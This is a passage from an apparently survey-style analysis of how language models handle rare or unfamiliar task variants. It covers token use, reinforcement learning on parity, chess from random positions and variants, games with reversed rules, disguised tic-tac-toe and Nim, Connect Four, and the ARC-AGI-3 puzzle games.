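Accuracy doesn't follow the number of repositories in each language. It is higher in Befunge-98 than in Brainfuck, which has many times more repositories, and higher in Shakespeare, in which programs look like plays, than in Whitespace. Five languages and a handful of solved problems are limited evidence, but they suggest that the design of the language accounts for a good part of the drop. Sharma and Chopra also limited each response to 32,000 tokens, which may have cut some attempts short if the limit included hidden reasoning.

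The results leave little doubt that reasoning models of early 2026 could fail badly on unfamiliar versions of problems they otherwise solved every time. It is much less clear than with shifts 12 and 13 how much of the failure comes from unfamiliarity.

### The cost in tokens

A reasoning model can be as accurate on an unfamiliar task as on a familiar one but need a longer chain of thought to get there. The difference in difficulty then shows up in the number of tokens rather than in accuracy. OpenAI disclosed that number for o1, even though it hid the text of the chain of thought.

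On the original test items, o1 was almost as accurate on the rare variant as on the common one in all five tasks. It still used far more tokens for the rare variant on acronyms and ciphers, but about the same number for both variants on sorting, Pig Latin and the linear formulas. The acronym difference is weaker evidence of a frequency effect than the cipher difference, because the acronym variants are less evenly matched in difficulty. The model also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable, on all four tasks where McCoy and colleagues checked.

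Token counts generally rise with difficulty. In *OckBench* (2025), nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models used more tokens on problems they solved less often. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 83.8% on the easiest to 5.7% on the hardest, while average responses from the four models tested grew from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000.

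But the relationship can reverse when a model fails. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), which covers much harder mathematics, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 101,700 tokens on failed attempts at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same decline. The paper's simplest explanation is that models drop a line of reasoning sooner when the problem is hard. A low token count on a rare task could therefore mean that the task was easy or that the model stopped early, so a fair comparison has to use only correct answers.

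Even correct answers can contain a lot of unnecessary text, so *Think Fast* (2026) takes eight solutions to each problem and counts the tokens in the shortest correct one. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures the shortest opening part of a chain of thought that is enough for the model to give the right answer. Either measure would help separate necessary reasoning on a rare task from second-guessing.

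Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, found that such doubts can take a lot of extra computation. They had reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning first, then let them reason normally and measured how far the initial guesses were from the answer they reached. In one example, DeepSeek-R1's first guess at a letter count was 2. It then counted correctly and got 3, but kept checking.

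They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output. In the main results, responses were at least 21% longer for the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the final answer. The models took about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whether the guess was close or not, and the extra length came afterwards. This suggests that question difficulty alone doesn't explain both the worse guesses and the longer reasoning.

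To test the cause, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the 14-billion-parameter model's prompt as soon as the model reached an answer. This cut the remaining reasoning by 31% to 53%, and accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Training the model to make wrong first guesses made its reasoning longer.

This could explain some of o1's extra tokens. A quick guess is probably more accurate on a common variant than on a rare one, so on a rare variant the guess would conflict with the calculation more often and lead to more checking. That is only an inference, because Dang and colleagues did not vary how common their tasks were. The other token studies don't compare common and rare versions of the same task either, so it remains open whether newer models still use more tokens on the rare ones. Someone could test this fairly easily on a model with a visible chain of thought, by counting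 the tokens up to the first correct answer at shifts 12 and 13.

### What reinforcement learning does with rare methods

A model can be able to use a method that is rare in its training text. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning might lead a model to use such a method.

Their main task is parity. The input is a row of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is their product. Some training examples give only the answer, while longer ones also show the running product after each number. The long method is easy to learn because every step is a single multiplication. Learning to give the answer directly is extremely hard, because changing any one number reverses the answer.

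A small transformer trained on data in which 25% of the examples were long was still no better than chance after about ten million examples when it always produced its most probable next token. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for the correct final answer. Accuracy rose to 100% within a few rounds, and the typical answer grew from one number to 50 numbers.

The model had in fact learned the long method during pretraining, but seldom used it. When it sampled its answers at random, it produced long ones about as often as they occurred in its training data. Those were nearly always right, while the short ones were right half the time. Suppose that a share *p* of the answers are long and that training keeps only the correct ones. The new share is

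p′ = p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The odds of a long answer double with each round, so if 25% of answers are long at the start, the share rises to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. Even a starting share of 1% would pass 50% after seven rounds.

A model that always takes the most probable token will write long answers only if they make up just over one third of its training examples. The first number of a long answer matches the short answer half the time by chance. After the model writes that number, the relative weights are therefore *p* for continuing and (1 − *p*)/2 for stopping, where *p* is the share of long answers, and the two are equal when *p* is one third. Below that threshold, the usual way of testing a model would not show that it had learned the method.

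Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model, provided that the long examples are not too rare for the length of the input. They saw the same behaviour in small transformers that learned to multiply and in Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems. The theory is about a rare way of answering rather than the rare tasks tested in the cipher experiments, but it could still explain why o1 did so well on rare variants. GPT-4 could do most base-9 sums after sixteen worked examples but not from the instruction alone, which is roughly how a model would behave if it had learned a method but seldom used it.

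Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the model already sometimes gets right, because if every attempt at a variant fails, there is nothing to reward. Zhang and colleagues tested this limit with models that had seen word problems of two to ten operations in pretraining. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning made a single attempt more likely to succeed but did not increase the number of problems the model could solve in 128 attempts. It did increase the number of longer problems solved when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could already sometimes solve.

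Pretraining also affects how much later training achieves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers trained chess models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then on written reasoning, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model's next-token prediction error after pretraining was a good predictor of its puzzle performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This result concerns pretraining as a whole, not how often particular positions appeared. Pleiss and colleagues address frequency more directly by running GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort on familiar and unfamiliar positions.

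### Strategic features in a model trained on a game

Higher accuracy after reinforcement learning isn't enough to show what a model has learned about a game. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) examines the internals of three small models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, as they learn tic-tac-toe through reinforcement learning. The game has only 5,478 legal positions, so a program can find the best moves in all of them.

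The trained models chose a best move in 27% to 76% of positions, compared with 0.4% to 8% for the untrained versions when forced to use the same answer format. But their accuracy depended on how the prompt presented the board. The best model fell from 73% to 44% when it got a grid of characters instead of a description in words. Replacing X and O with other symbols reduced accuracy less.

The models also made little use of symmetry. Rotating or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the game, so the best move rotates or reflects with it. The models chose corresponding moves about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on that group of boards.

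Nagar and Tan then measured how clearly different kinds of position separated in the internal activity of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In a middle layer, separation by stage of the game rose from 274 to 2,330 during training. Separation by strategic situation, such as a need to block or a chance to win at once, rose from 82 to 194, while separation by symmetry fell from 26 to 12. The researchers also fitted simple classifiers to identify properties of a position from the model's activity. Even before the training, the classifiers identified whose turn it was and the stage of the game perfectly. They identified strategy and symmetry less well, and did no better after the training.

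The researchers conclude that the models learned to make better use of information already explicit in the prompt but gained no new grasp of strategy. The symmetry result supports this conclusion because it also appears in the models' moves. The evidence on strategy is less direct. Some strategic information was present from the start, and a model that finds a best move in three out of four positions must be using something that correlates with good play. When Nagar and Tan copied late-layer activity from one board to another with a different best move, the model's choice switched to match in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 12 when the activity came from an unrelated board. The late layers therefore carry, in some form, the information that decides the move.

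All the measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. They would miss a threat that the model worked out only while writing its chain of thought. The study also covers only one simple game and models far smaller than o1 or GPT-5, and Nagar and Tan make no claim about models that large.

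## Chess and card games with changed rules or unfamiliar positions

For models larger than Nagar and Tan's, most evidence on games comes from chess. The best-known early tests, from 2023, didn't require the models to choose a move.

### Legal openings and matching cards

Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether short chess openings were legal. With step-by-step prompting, it was right 87.8% of the time for ordinary chess and 53.6% of the time when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. Guessing would score 50%. In a comprehension check, GPT-4 named the swapped pieces' starting squares correctly every time.

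GPT-4 scored too high to have simply ignored the exchange. Every opening was legal under exactly one of the two arrangements, so a model that judged them all by the ordinary one would have got nearly every question wrong. GPT-4 must have either used the new arrangement some of the time or lost track of the board and guessed. The rotated map gave clearer evidence of default-rule errors, because GPT-4 scored below chance on it.

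In the SET test, GPT-4 saw a board of twelve cards and had to find the one that completes a set with two given cards. Its accuracy fell from 100% under the ordinary rules to 61% when the rule for number was reversed. Part of this drop could come from added difficulty. In ordinary SET, any two cards determine the third. For example, if one card shows one symbol and the other shows two, the third must show three. Under the reversed rule, the third card can show either one or two, so the solver has two possible cards to look for. This small extra burden seems unlikely to explain a 39-point drop. Wu and colleagues also made the task harder by giving GPT-4 only one card of the set, or none, and found that its accuracy under the two rules rose and fell together.

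The drops show that GPT-4 applied a changed rule unreliably, even when it could state the change. But GPT-4 did not play against an opponent or try to win in either test, so the results provide no evidence about how it would have played.

### One move in each of 1,500 positions

Pleiss and colleagues did ask for moves, but only one per position, and they kept the standard rules. They used 500 positions of each of the three kinds described earlier: common positions from well-known openings, positions reached after each side made ten random moves, and positions in which a program had scattered the pieces over the board.

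The researchers used a database of master games to judge how familiar a position was. To see how much of a game the database covers, they had an engine play 50 games and looked up every position. Nearly all the early positions were in the database, but coverage fell quickly and was lowest around move 30.

Each prompt gave the position in a standard text notation and asked for the strongest move, with a justification of at most three sentences. The researchers scored the answers by centipawn loss, where a centipawn is one hundredth of the value of a pawn. The chess engine Stockfish estimated the value of the position to the player before and after the move, and the loss is

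loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1000)

The best move has a loss of zero. A loss below 10 means the move is about as good as the engine's choice, and a loss well above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as 1,000, the same as a move that allows checkmate.

The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at their lowest reasoning settings.

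| Positions | Gemini, illegal moves | Gemini, average loss | Claude, illegal moves | Claude, average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.2% | 14 | 2.2% | 35 |
| Random moves | 8.2% | 207 | 17.0% | 434 |
| Random placement | 51.6% | 729 | 72.0% | 830 |

The penalty for illegal moves accounts for most of the loss in the last row (720 of Claude's 830). But the legal moves were poor too. Without the penalty, both models would have lost roughly 400 centipawns per move in the random-placement positions, more than the value of a knight. OpenAI's GPT models showed the same pattern, and without extended reasoning, their legal moves in these positions were no better than random ones.

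In common positions, the models often gave known opening moves that the engine did not rank first. In one position from the Ruy López, an opening players have studied for centuries, GPT-5 gave one standard reply at minimal reasoning effort (a loss of 43) and another at moderate effort (a loss of 13). Stockfish's top-ranked move was a different one, which the random player happened to pick.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the models depend on patterns tied to familiar positions and have not learned chess in a general form. They consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because a player who has learned the rules may need more time in a strange position but shouldn't break the rules more often. They are more cautious about move quality, which may also reflect how hard the positions are.

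### Other differences between the positions

A weakness of the argument from illegal moves is that randomly scattered pieces often attack a king. The player to move was in check in 54% of the random-placement positions, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. A player in check must get out of it on that move, which rules out most otherwise legal moves. The rules haven't changed, but following them takes an extra step, and the notation doesn't mark the check.

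In the random-placement group, positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of illegal moves, depending on the model. In one example where White's king was in check, GPT-3.5 tried to promote a pawn, and GPT-5 at minimal effort tried to capture with a knight. Neither move dealt with the check.

Pleiss and colleagues report these figures and show that checks don't fully explain the trend. When they left out positions with a check, GPT-4o still made illegal moves more often in random-placement positions (51.7%) than in random-move positions (32.7%). This rise is about half the rise across all positions, but it is better evidence that unfamiliarity leads to illegal moves.

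Unfamiliarity might also explain some of the errors models make when a player is in check, since this seldom happens in the openings that fill books and databases. Testing this would require comparing familiar and unfamiliar positions that all contain a check, but only two of the 500 common positions had one.

The groups also differ in material. Each side has about 39 pawns' worth in the common positions, which is almost all its pieces, and about 25 in the random-placement positions. The common positions also come from early in the game, when few moves are disastrous. Even a random legal move there loses only about 100 centipawns, judging by the ratio the researchers report between GPT-5 and random play.

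To adjust for this, they divided each model's average loss on legal moves by the loss from random play in the same group. The models still did worst in the random-placement positions. But this adjustment only accounts for how damaging a bad move is, and a position can also be difficult because its good moves are hard to see. The researchers argue that no one can fully separate familiarity from difficulty in chess without controlling the training text, since an unusual structure is part of what makes a position unfamiliar.

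Nobody has tested people on these positions, though the results would help. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan in which both novices and experts detected checks with an error rate below 1%, even when letters replaced the usual piece symbols. This suggests that people would usually overlook fewer checks than the models did. However, the experiment changed the notation, not the kind of position, and its participants didn't have to find a good move.

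The 72% figure for Claude needs a further correction because it partly measures whether Claude followed the required answer format. The researchers limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens, and 200 of its 500 answers in the random-placement group reached the limit, compared with none in the common group. In these answers, Claude reasoned at length instead of giving the short answer the prompt required, and the researchers counted nearly all of them as illegal moves. Without them, its illegal-move rate was 54.3%, close to Gemini's. The true rate could be higher or lower, since Claude may have reasoned at length mainly about the hardest positions.

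Some of the errors could also come from misreading the board. The text notation for a scattered position is an unusual string of letters and numbers, which the model's tokenizer may split into unfamiliar tokens. Pleiss and colleagues raise this possibility but did not try other ways of presenting the positions. If it is right, unfamiliar text would still cause these errors, but the errors would be weaker evidence of how well the models know chess.

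### What more reasoning changed

The researchers also ran GPT-5 at moderate reasoning effort. In their main analysis, its average loss was 11.7 in common positions and 298.8 in random-placement ones. They asked for each move in two notations. The table gives the results for the second, which are similar.

| Positions | Legal, minimal effort | Legal, moderate effort | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort |
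|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 97.0% | 100.0% | 56 | 9 |
| Random moves | 79.0% | 100.0% | 441 | 70 |
| Random placement | 35.0% | 87.6% | 838 | 287 |

Reasoning reduced the loss by far the most in random-placement positions, by about 550 centipawns compared with fewer than 50 in common ones. Yet Pleiss and colleagues report that the relative gap widened. In their main analysis, the loss in random-placement positions was about 16 times that in common positions at minimal reasoning effort and about 25 times at moderate effort.

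Both descriptions are correct, but the ratio is a poor measure here. It grew because the loss in common positions had fallen almost to zero, even though the difference between the two groups shrank by nearly two-thirds. A much stronger player can also have a high ratio. The researchers also tested Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network engine that learned by playing against itself. It made no illegal moves, and its average loss ranged from about 4 in one group to about 54 in another. If those were the common and random-placement groups, as seems likely, its ratio was about 14, close to that of GPT-5 at minimal effort.

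Pleiss and colleagues suggest that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorized. They point out that each 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in common positions, 7.2% in random-move positions and 3.8% in random-placement positions. But these figures are the total percentage reduction divided by the number of tokens, and GPT-5 used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a random-placement one. No loss can fall by more than 100%, so positions that need five times as much reasoning will almost always show a smaller gain per token.

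The results for random-move positions fit their interpretation badly. None of these positions is in the database, yet reasoning reduced the loss by 85%, compared with 77% in common positions, and GPT-5 made no illegal moves. If reasoning mostly helped with recall, it should have helped less here. The researchers could reply that random-move positions still resemble ordinary openings, so memorized patterns remain useful. That may be true, but it makes the distinction between recall and reasoning hard to test.

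With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 still made illegal moves in 21.9% of the random-placement positions with a check, but in only 0.9% of those without one, or about two positions. It therefore has a specific problem with checks, and there is little sign of a general failure to follow the rules in unfamiliar positions. Its legal moves were still much worse than in common positions, with an average loss of 186 centipawns. In the example where GPT-3.5 did not respond to the check, GPT-5 responded with a legal capture, but the move lost 992 centipawns because it let Black stop a pawn that was about to promote.

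The study also compares generations of GPT models without extended reasoning. With each step, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the loss in common positions fell by about 70%. In random-placement positions, it fell by 9% and then 6%. This supports the frequency account's prediction that models will improve more easily on familiar material, though two steps are too few to establish a trend. Moderate reasoning reduced the loss in random-placement positions by 65%, several times as much as the two steps together.

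### Chess models with known training data

Researchers can control the training data more easily with a smaller model. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a 270-million-parameter model on about half a billion chess positions, each labelled with Stockfish's best move. The model has the same kind of architecture as a language model, but it takes only chess positions as input and outputs only moves.

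Before training, the researchers removed every position that could arise only after a pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens or one where a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. They tested the model on these and other kinds of position it had never seen. The table shows how often the model's move was legal and how often it matched Stockfish's first choice.

| Positions | Seen this kind in training | Legal | Matched Stockfish |
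|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Yes | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with removed kinds of position | No | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Positions from ordinary games | Yes | 100% | 56.3% |
| Extra pieces of one type | No | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | No | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | No | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The puzzles give the fairest comparison, because they normally have only one good move at each step, while an opening position may have several almost equal ones. On the unfamiliar puzzles, the model's accuracy was about three percentage points lower for the first move and four points lower for the whole solution, a much smaller drop than Claude's or Gemini's. But each of these boards is unusual in only one way, such as having an extra queen in an otherwise normal endgame. When the researchers filled the board with knights and rooks, the model still made mostly legal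 moves but almost never good ones.

The model made only four illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles, and these also involved the safety of the king. In each, it moved a pinned piece, one that was shielding its own king from attack. A pinned piece appeared in 342 of the puzzle positions, so the model usually avoided this mistake, unlike the language models.

A model can evidently learn to follow the rules of chess well beyond the positions in its training data, but it may need a lot of training data to do so. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained small models on positions paired with their best moves and tested them on checkmate puzzles. A model trained on 13 million puzzle positions made legal moves 98.5% of the time, compared with 28.3% for one trained on about 55,000 positions from engine games. Tang attributes the difference to the kinds of position in the training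 data. That may be part of the reason, but the first model also trained on more than 200 times as many positions.

Mészáros and colleagues also had their model play whole games of Chess960, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in a random order. In a tournament against weakened versions of Stockfish, the model finished between levels 2 and 3 in ordinary chess, but between levels 0 and 1 in Chess960. The difficulty of Chess960 probably does not explain the drop, because the model's opponents had to play the same positions. A full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides, so a lack of memorized openings does not fully explain it either.

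On Lichess, a public chess site, the model did almost as well in Chess960, where it was rated above 42.9% of players, as in ordinary chess, where it was rated above 48.5%. The researchers suggest that Chess960 weakens people too, because they also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way in either game.

An earlier model, whose methods Mészáros and colleagues largely followed, lost much more. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) reports that this model, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 in fast games of ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960. Its Chess960 opponents were all computer programs, many of which presumably search as Stockfish does, so the larger drop fits the explanation. The size of the drop is uncertain, though, because the two ratings come from different pools of players.

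### A changed way to win

In Chess960, the aim is still to checkmate the king. Mészáros and colleagues also tested Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. White wins by checkmate as usual, but Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The model finished last in the Horde tournament, behind the weakest engine. It won 31 of its 250 games as White and, according to the paper's table of results, 45 of 250 as Black. (The text gives 76 wins as Black, which appears to be the total for both colours.)

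The researchers suggest that as Black the model adapted to the new objective, because it took White's pieces. However, its only input was the position, so it could not have known that the way to win had changed. Capturing undefended pieces is a good habit in ordinary chess and would win some games of Horde without any adaptation. The model's losses also don't show that it disregarded a stated goal, since it was never given one.

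Researchers can tell a language model that a familiar game has a new goal. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) reversed the winning condition in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes, so that, for example, a player who gets three in a row loses. The study tested 14 models that accept both images and text. They saw finished boards and had to name the winner or the loser. No game was a draw, so guessing would score 50%.

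Average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. The drop remained when the models got the board as text. It also remained when they reasoned step by step, with accuracy of 85.0% under the usual rules and 74.1% under the reversed ones. GPT-5.2 scored 88.0% and 76.4% without step-by-step prompting. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better under the reversed rules. One small model, Molmo2-4B, got 22% of the reversed Reversi questions right. A score so far below chance means it usually gave the answer for the ordinary game.

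Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" with made-up labels, so a prompt might say that the player with fewer pieces "is KAP" and the other player "is POM". The drop almost disappeared, with accuracy at 65.4% under the usual rules and 63.1% under the reversed ones. The boards were the same and the reasoning was no shorter, so the reversed rules themselves can't be much harder to apply. When the prompt added that KAP means a favourable outcome, accuracy under the reversed rules fell back to 53.5%. The models seem to associate having more pieces, or three in a row, with doing well, and this association interferes with applying the stated rule.

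Further training on one version of the rules similarly improved a model's accuracy on that version and lowered it on the other, while training on both improved accuracy more broadly. This is better evidence of cause than a comparison of common and rare games, because the experimenter controlled which rules the models were trained on. But like the 2023 tests, these tests measured only the models' judgments. How accurately a model names the winner may not show how well it chooses moves.

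### Whole games played by language models

A stronger test would compare language models' results in complete games played under the usual rules and under changed rules. No published study seems to do this, although several come close.

*LLM CHESS* (2025) and *Game Arena* (2026) both test models on chess with the standard rules. *LLM CHESS* had more than 50 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random, then matched the better ones against an engine of adjustable strength. In *Game Arena*, each pair of models plays 40 games, and a model that keeps proposing illegal moves loses. *Game Arena* also has a second mode, which is meant to make the models less dependent on a few openings. Rada and Lisý also had models play whole games, but their disguised versions of tic-tac-toe keep the original rules.

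The closest attempt is *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about how models debate one another. Models played whole games against GPT-4o of Nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, and Fibonacci Nim, in which a player can take at most twice as many objects as the opponent just took. They played both games in the normal form, where taking the last object wins, and in the misère form, where it loses. However, the published comparison averages the results from the two forms, so it can't show whether reversing the winning rule made the models play worse.

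When asked to choose a single move, GPT-4o chose the best one 95% of the time in Nim and 33% of the time in Fibonacci Nim, and the other four models showed similar gaps. Nim is more famous, so the frequency account predicts that models will do better at it. But Fibonacci Nim is also harder, because the best move depends on the opponent's last move as well as on the objects that remain.

Even separate win rates for normal and misère Nim could hide a drop, since the same move is often best in both. With heaps of five and three, a player should take two from the larger heap in either form. With heaps of three and one, the best moves differ. In normal Nim, the player should take two from the larger heap, leaving two heaps of one. In misère Nim, the player should take the whole heap of three, which forces the opponent to take the last object and lose. A model that kept to the normal strategy would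 play most of a misère game correctly and go wrong only near the end, so an experimenter would need to score the moves in positions where the best moves differ.

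## Disguised games and games the model has not met

Disguising Nim makes its wording rare but leaves every best move the same, whereas reversing whether taking the last object wins or loses changes some of them. The player of a disguised game doesn't have to plan further ahead or choose from fewer good moves. A disguise is therefore a more precise test of recall than scattered chess positions, which differ from familiar ones in difficulty as well as novelty.

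### Tic-tac-toe with numbers

In the number game that Rada and Lisý used, a player wins by holding three numbers that add up to 15. Suppose the opponent holds 2 and 6. The player blocks by claiming 7, because 2 + 6 + 7 = 15. On the matching tic-tac-toe board, whose top row is 2 7 6, the opponent holds the two top corners, and the player blocks by marking the square between them. Someone who remembers where to block on a board can't use that memory in the number game without seeing the connection, but anyone can find the 7 by subtracting 8 from 15.

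The numbers form a well-known magic square, so a model might recognize the disguised game. Rada and Lisý therefore made another version by adding 5 to every number. Players then choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30. They also tested the story about crossing a river.

Nine models played 100 games of each version against a program that always makes an optimal move, and went first in half. The score is the share of a model's moves that were optimal, leaving out positions where every legal move was equally good. The last two columns of the table show how often summaries of the model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe.

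| Model | Ordinary game | Sum to 15 | Sum to 30 | River story | Named it, sum to 30 | Named it, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42% | 48% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 90.1% | 77.9% | 83.5% | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 96.7% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 58% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 26% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63% | 44% |
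| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 41% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 44% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7% | 100% | 93.7% | 95.9% | 28% | 76% |

The models did not do worse in every disguise, as they should have if they were relying on memories of the ordinary board. No model did worse than in the ordinary game when the numbers had to add up to 15, and seven did a little better. When the numbers had to add up to 30, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS did worse, though the confidence intervals for GPT-5 nano's two scores overlap slightly. Four models did better, even though this version must be far rarer in text than tic-tac-toe.

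Rada and Lisý attribute the good scores in the first number game to the fame of the magic square. That can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also scored 99.1% with the altered numbers, where it named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning summaries. The number games may suit language models better, because a model can find a threat by adding instead of reading a board laid out in text. Nagar and Tan's small models were also sensitive to how the prompt presented the board. A disguise doesn't change the difficulty of the game itself, but it can make a position easier or harder to read. Every model also wrote more tokens per move in the number games than in the ordinary one, so the scores don't reflect all the extra work the disguise required.

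The river story lowered two scores by more than 20 points, perhaps partly because of its wording. The story is about crossing in three jumps, but a player can claim four or five lengths and wins if any three of them add up to 15. A model that took the story literally could misunderstand what the extra lengths are for.

### Recognition and recall

A disguise can't rule out recall if the model recognises the game. Rada and Lisý acknowledge this and add that their naming rates are a lower bound on recognition, since a model may recognise the game without naming it. They argue that if faulty recall caused the remaining mistakes, play should get worse when recognition fails. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in 92% of its summaries in the first number game and 26% in the second, yet it played equally well in both. They conclude that these mistakes come from reasoning at the time of the move.

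This reading is reasonable for the number games but fits the river story less well. The two models whose play suffered most in the river story, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5, also named tic-tac-toe least often. Recognition may matter little unless the stated rule is hard to apply. Rada and Lisý point out that Gemini's optimality fell much less steeply than its recognition, but the two rates can't be compared directly, because a player choosing at random would sometimes make an optimal move. A more direct test would take one version and compare a model's moves when its reasoning named the game with its moves when it didn't.

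One result in the ordinary game looks like an effect of rare positions. GPT-OSS did worse against a fallible search program than against a perfect one, with 68 draws instead of 80. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that seldom appear in text. But GPT-OSS lost slightly fewer games to the weaker opponent. It drew fewer because illegal or unreadable moves ended 23 games instead of 8. Such moves ended only 7 games against an opponent that moved at random, which should have produced the strangest positions. Those games were probably shorter, which would leave fewer chances for a failure, but rare positions are still a doubtful explanation.

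### Nim with light bulbs

Rada and Lisý also disguised the version of Nim in which the player who takes the last object loses. In one disguise, each heap became a light bulb that players dim. In another, the heaps became four characters fleeing across a grid. In a third, players add stones up to fixed targets instead of removing them.

Nim can be solved by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Positions where only heaps of one remain follow a separate rule. The experiment started with heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, which are 001, 011, 101 and 111 in binary. The columns contain two, two and four 1s, so the first player starts in a losing position.

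Most models played almost perfectly in all the disguises. The version with added stones caused the largest drops, from 98.0% to 91.7% for GPT-OSS and from 100% to 95.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. This may be because a player must take the extra step of subtracting each heap from its target before using the formula. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 named Nim in only about three-quarters of their reasoning summaries for this version but still played it almost perfectly.

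The models may have learned the strategy from their training text rather than worked it out for themselves. Many texts about Nim explain the binary method, and a model that has learned it can apply it to any set of heaps, however the game is described. Similarly, GPT-J converted decades to years as accurately for rare numbers as for common ones, because one rule covers every case. Disguising a game is therefore much better at detecting recall of particular positions than recall of a general method.

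### Ten losses at Connect Four

Even the strongest models can do badly at a famous game in its usual form, which suggests that familiarity is not enough for good play. Rada and Lisý tested models on Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a seven-column grid and try to line up four. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their games against a program that uses Monte Carlo tree search, which judges moves by simulating many games that continue at random. The program ran 5,000 simulations for each move.

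The models lost quickly, after about ten of their own moves on average. With perfect play on both sides, the first player wins only on their twenty-first move, the 41st of the game. The models knew the rules well enough to beat a random opponent in every game. Ten games per model is a small sample, and a model that would win a quarter of its games could still lose ten in a row by chance, but it is very unlikely that all three models did so.

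Whether this counts against the frequency account depends on which kind of text is counted. Connect Four is a familiar game, but people rarely publish move-by-move records of it, as they do for chess. A model's training text may therefore contain the rules thousands of times but few examples of good play. The game also has far too many positions to memorise, and a search program is a demanding opponent. Many casual human players would probably lose to it as well, though Rada and Lisý did not test any. The result does rule out using a game's fame to predict how well a model will play it.

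### Games that come without rules

The prompt for a disguised game still states the rules, but the prompt for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a few possible actions, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The prompt says only that the model is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model has to find out by experimenting what the actions do and what counts as winning.

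The designers tried to make prior reading useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and they avoid cultural conventions such as green for "go". Each game also had to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. As a practical check, the designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public and 110 are private, and the private games' mechanics overlap little with those of the public ones.

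Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule, and it doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, it is

score = (human actions / model actions)²

with a cap that limits the credit for beating people. A model that needs 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 gets 1% for that level, and one that finishes every level with twice the human number gets 25% overall. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the easy first level is worth one fifteenth of the total, so a model that finished only the first levels, as efficiently as people, would score about 6.7%.

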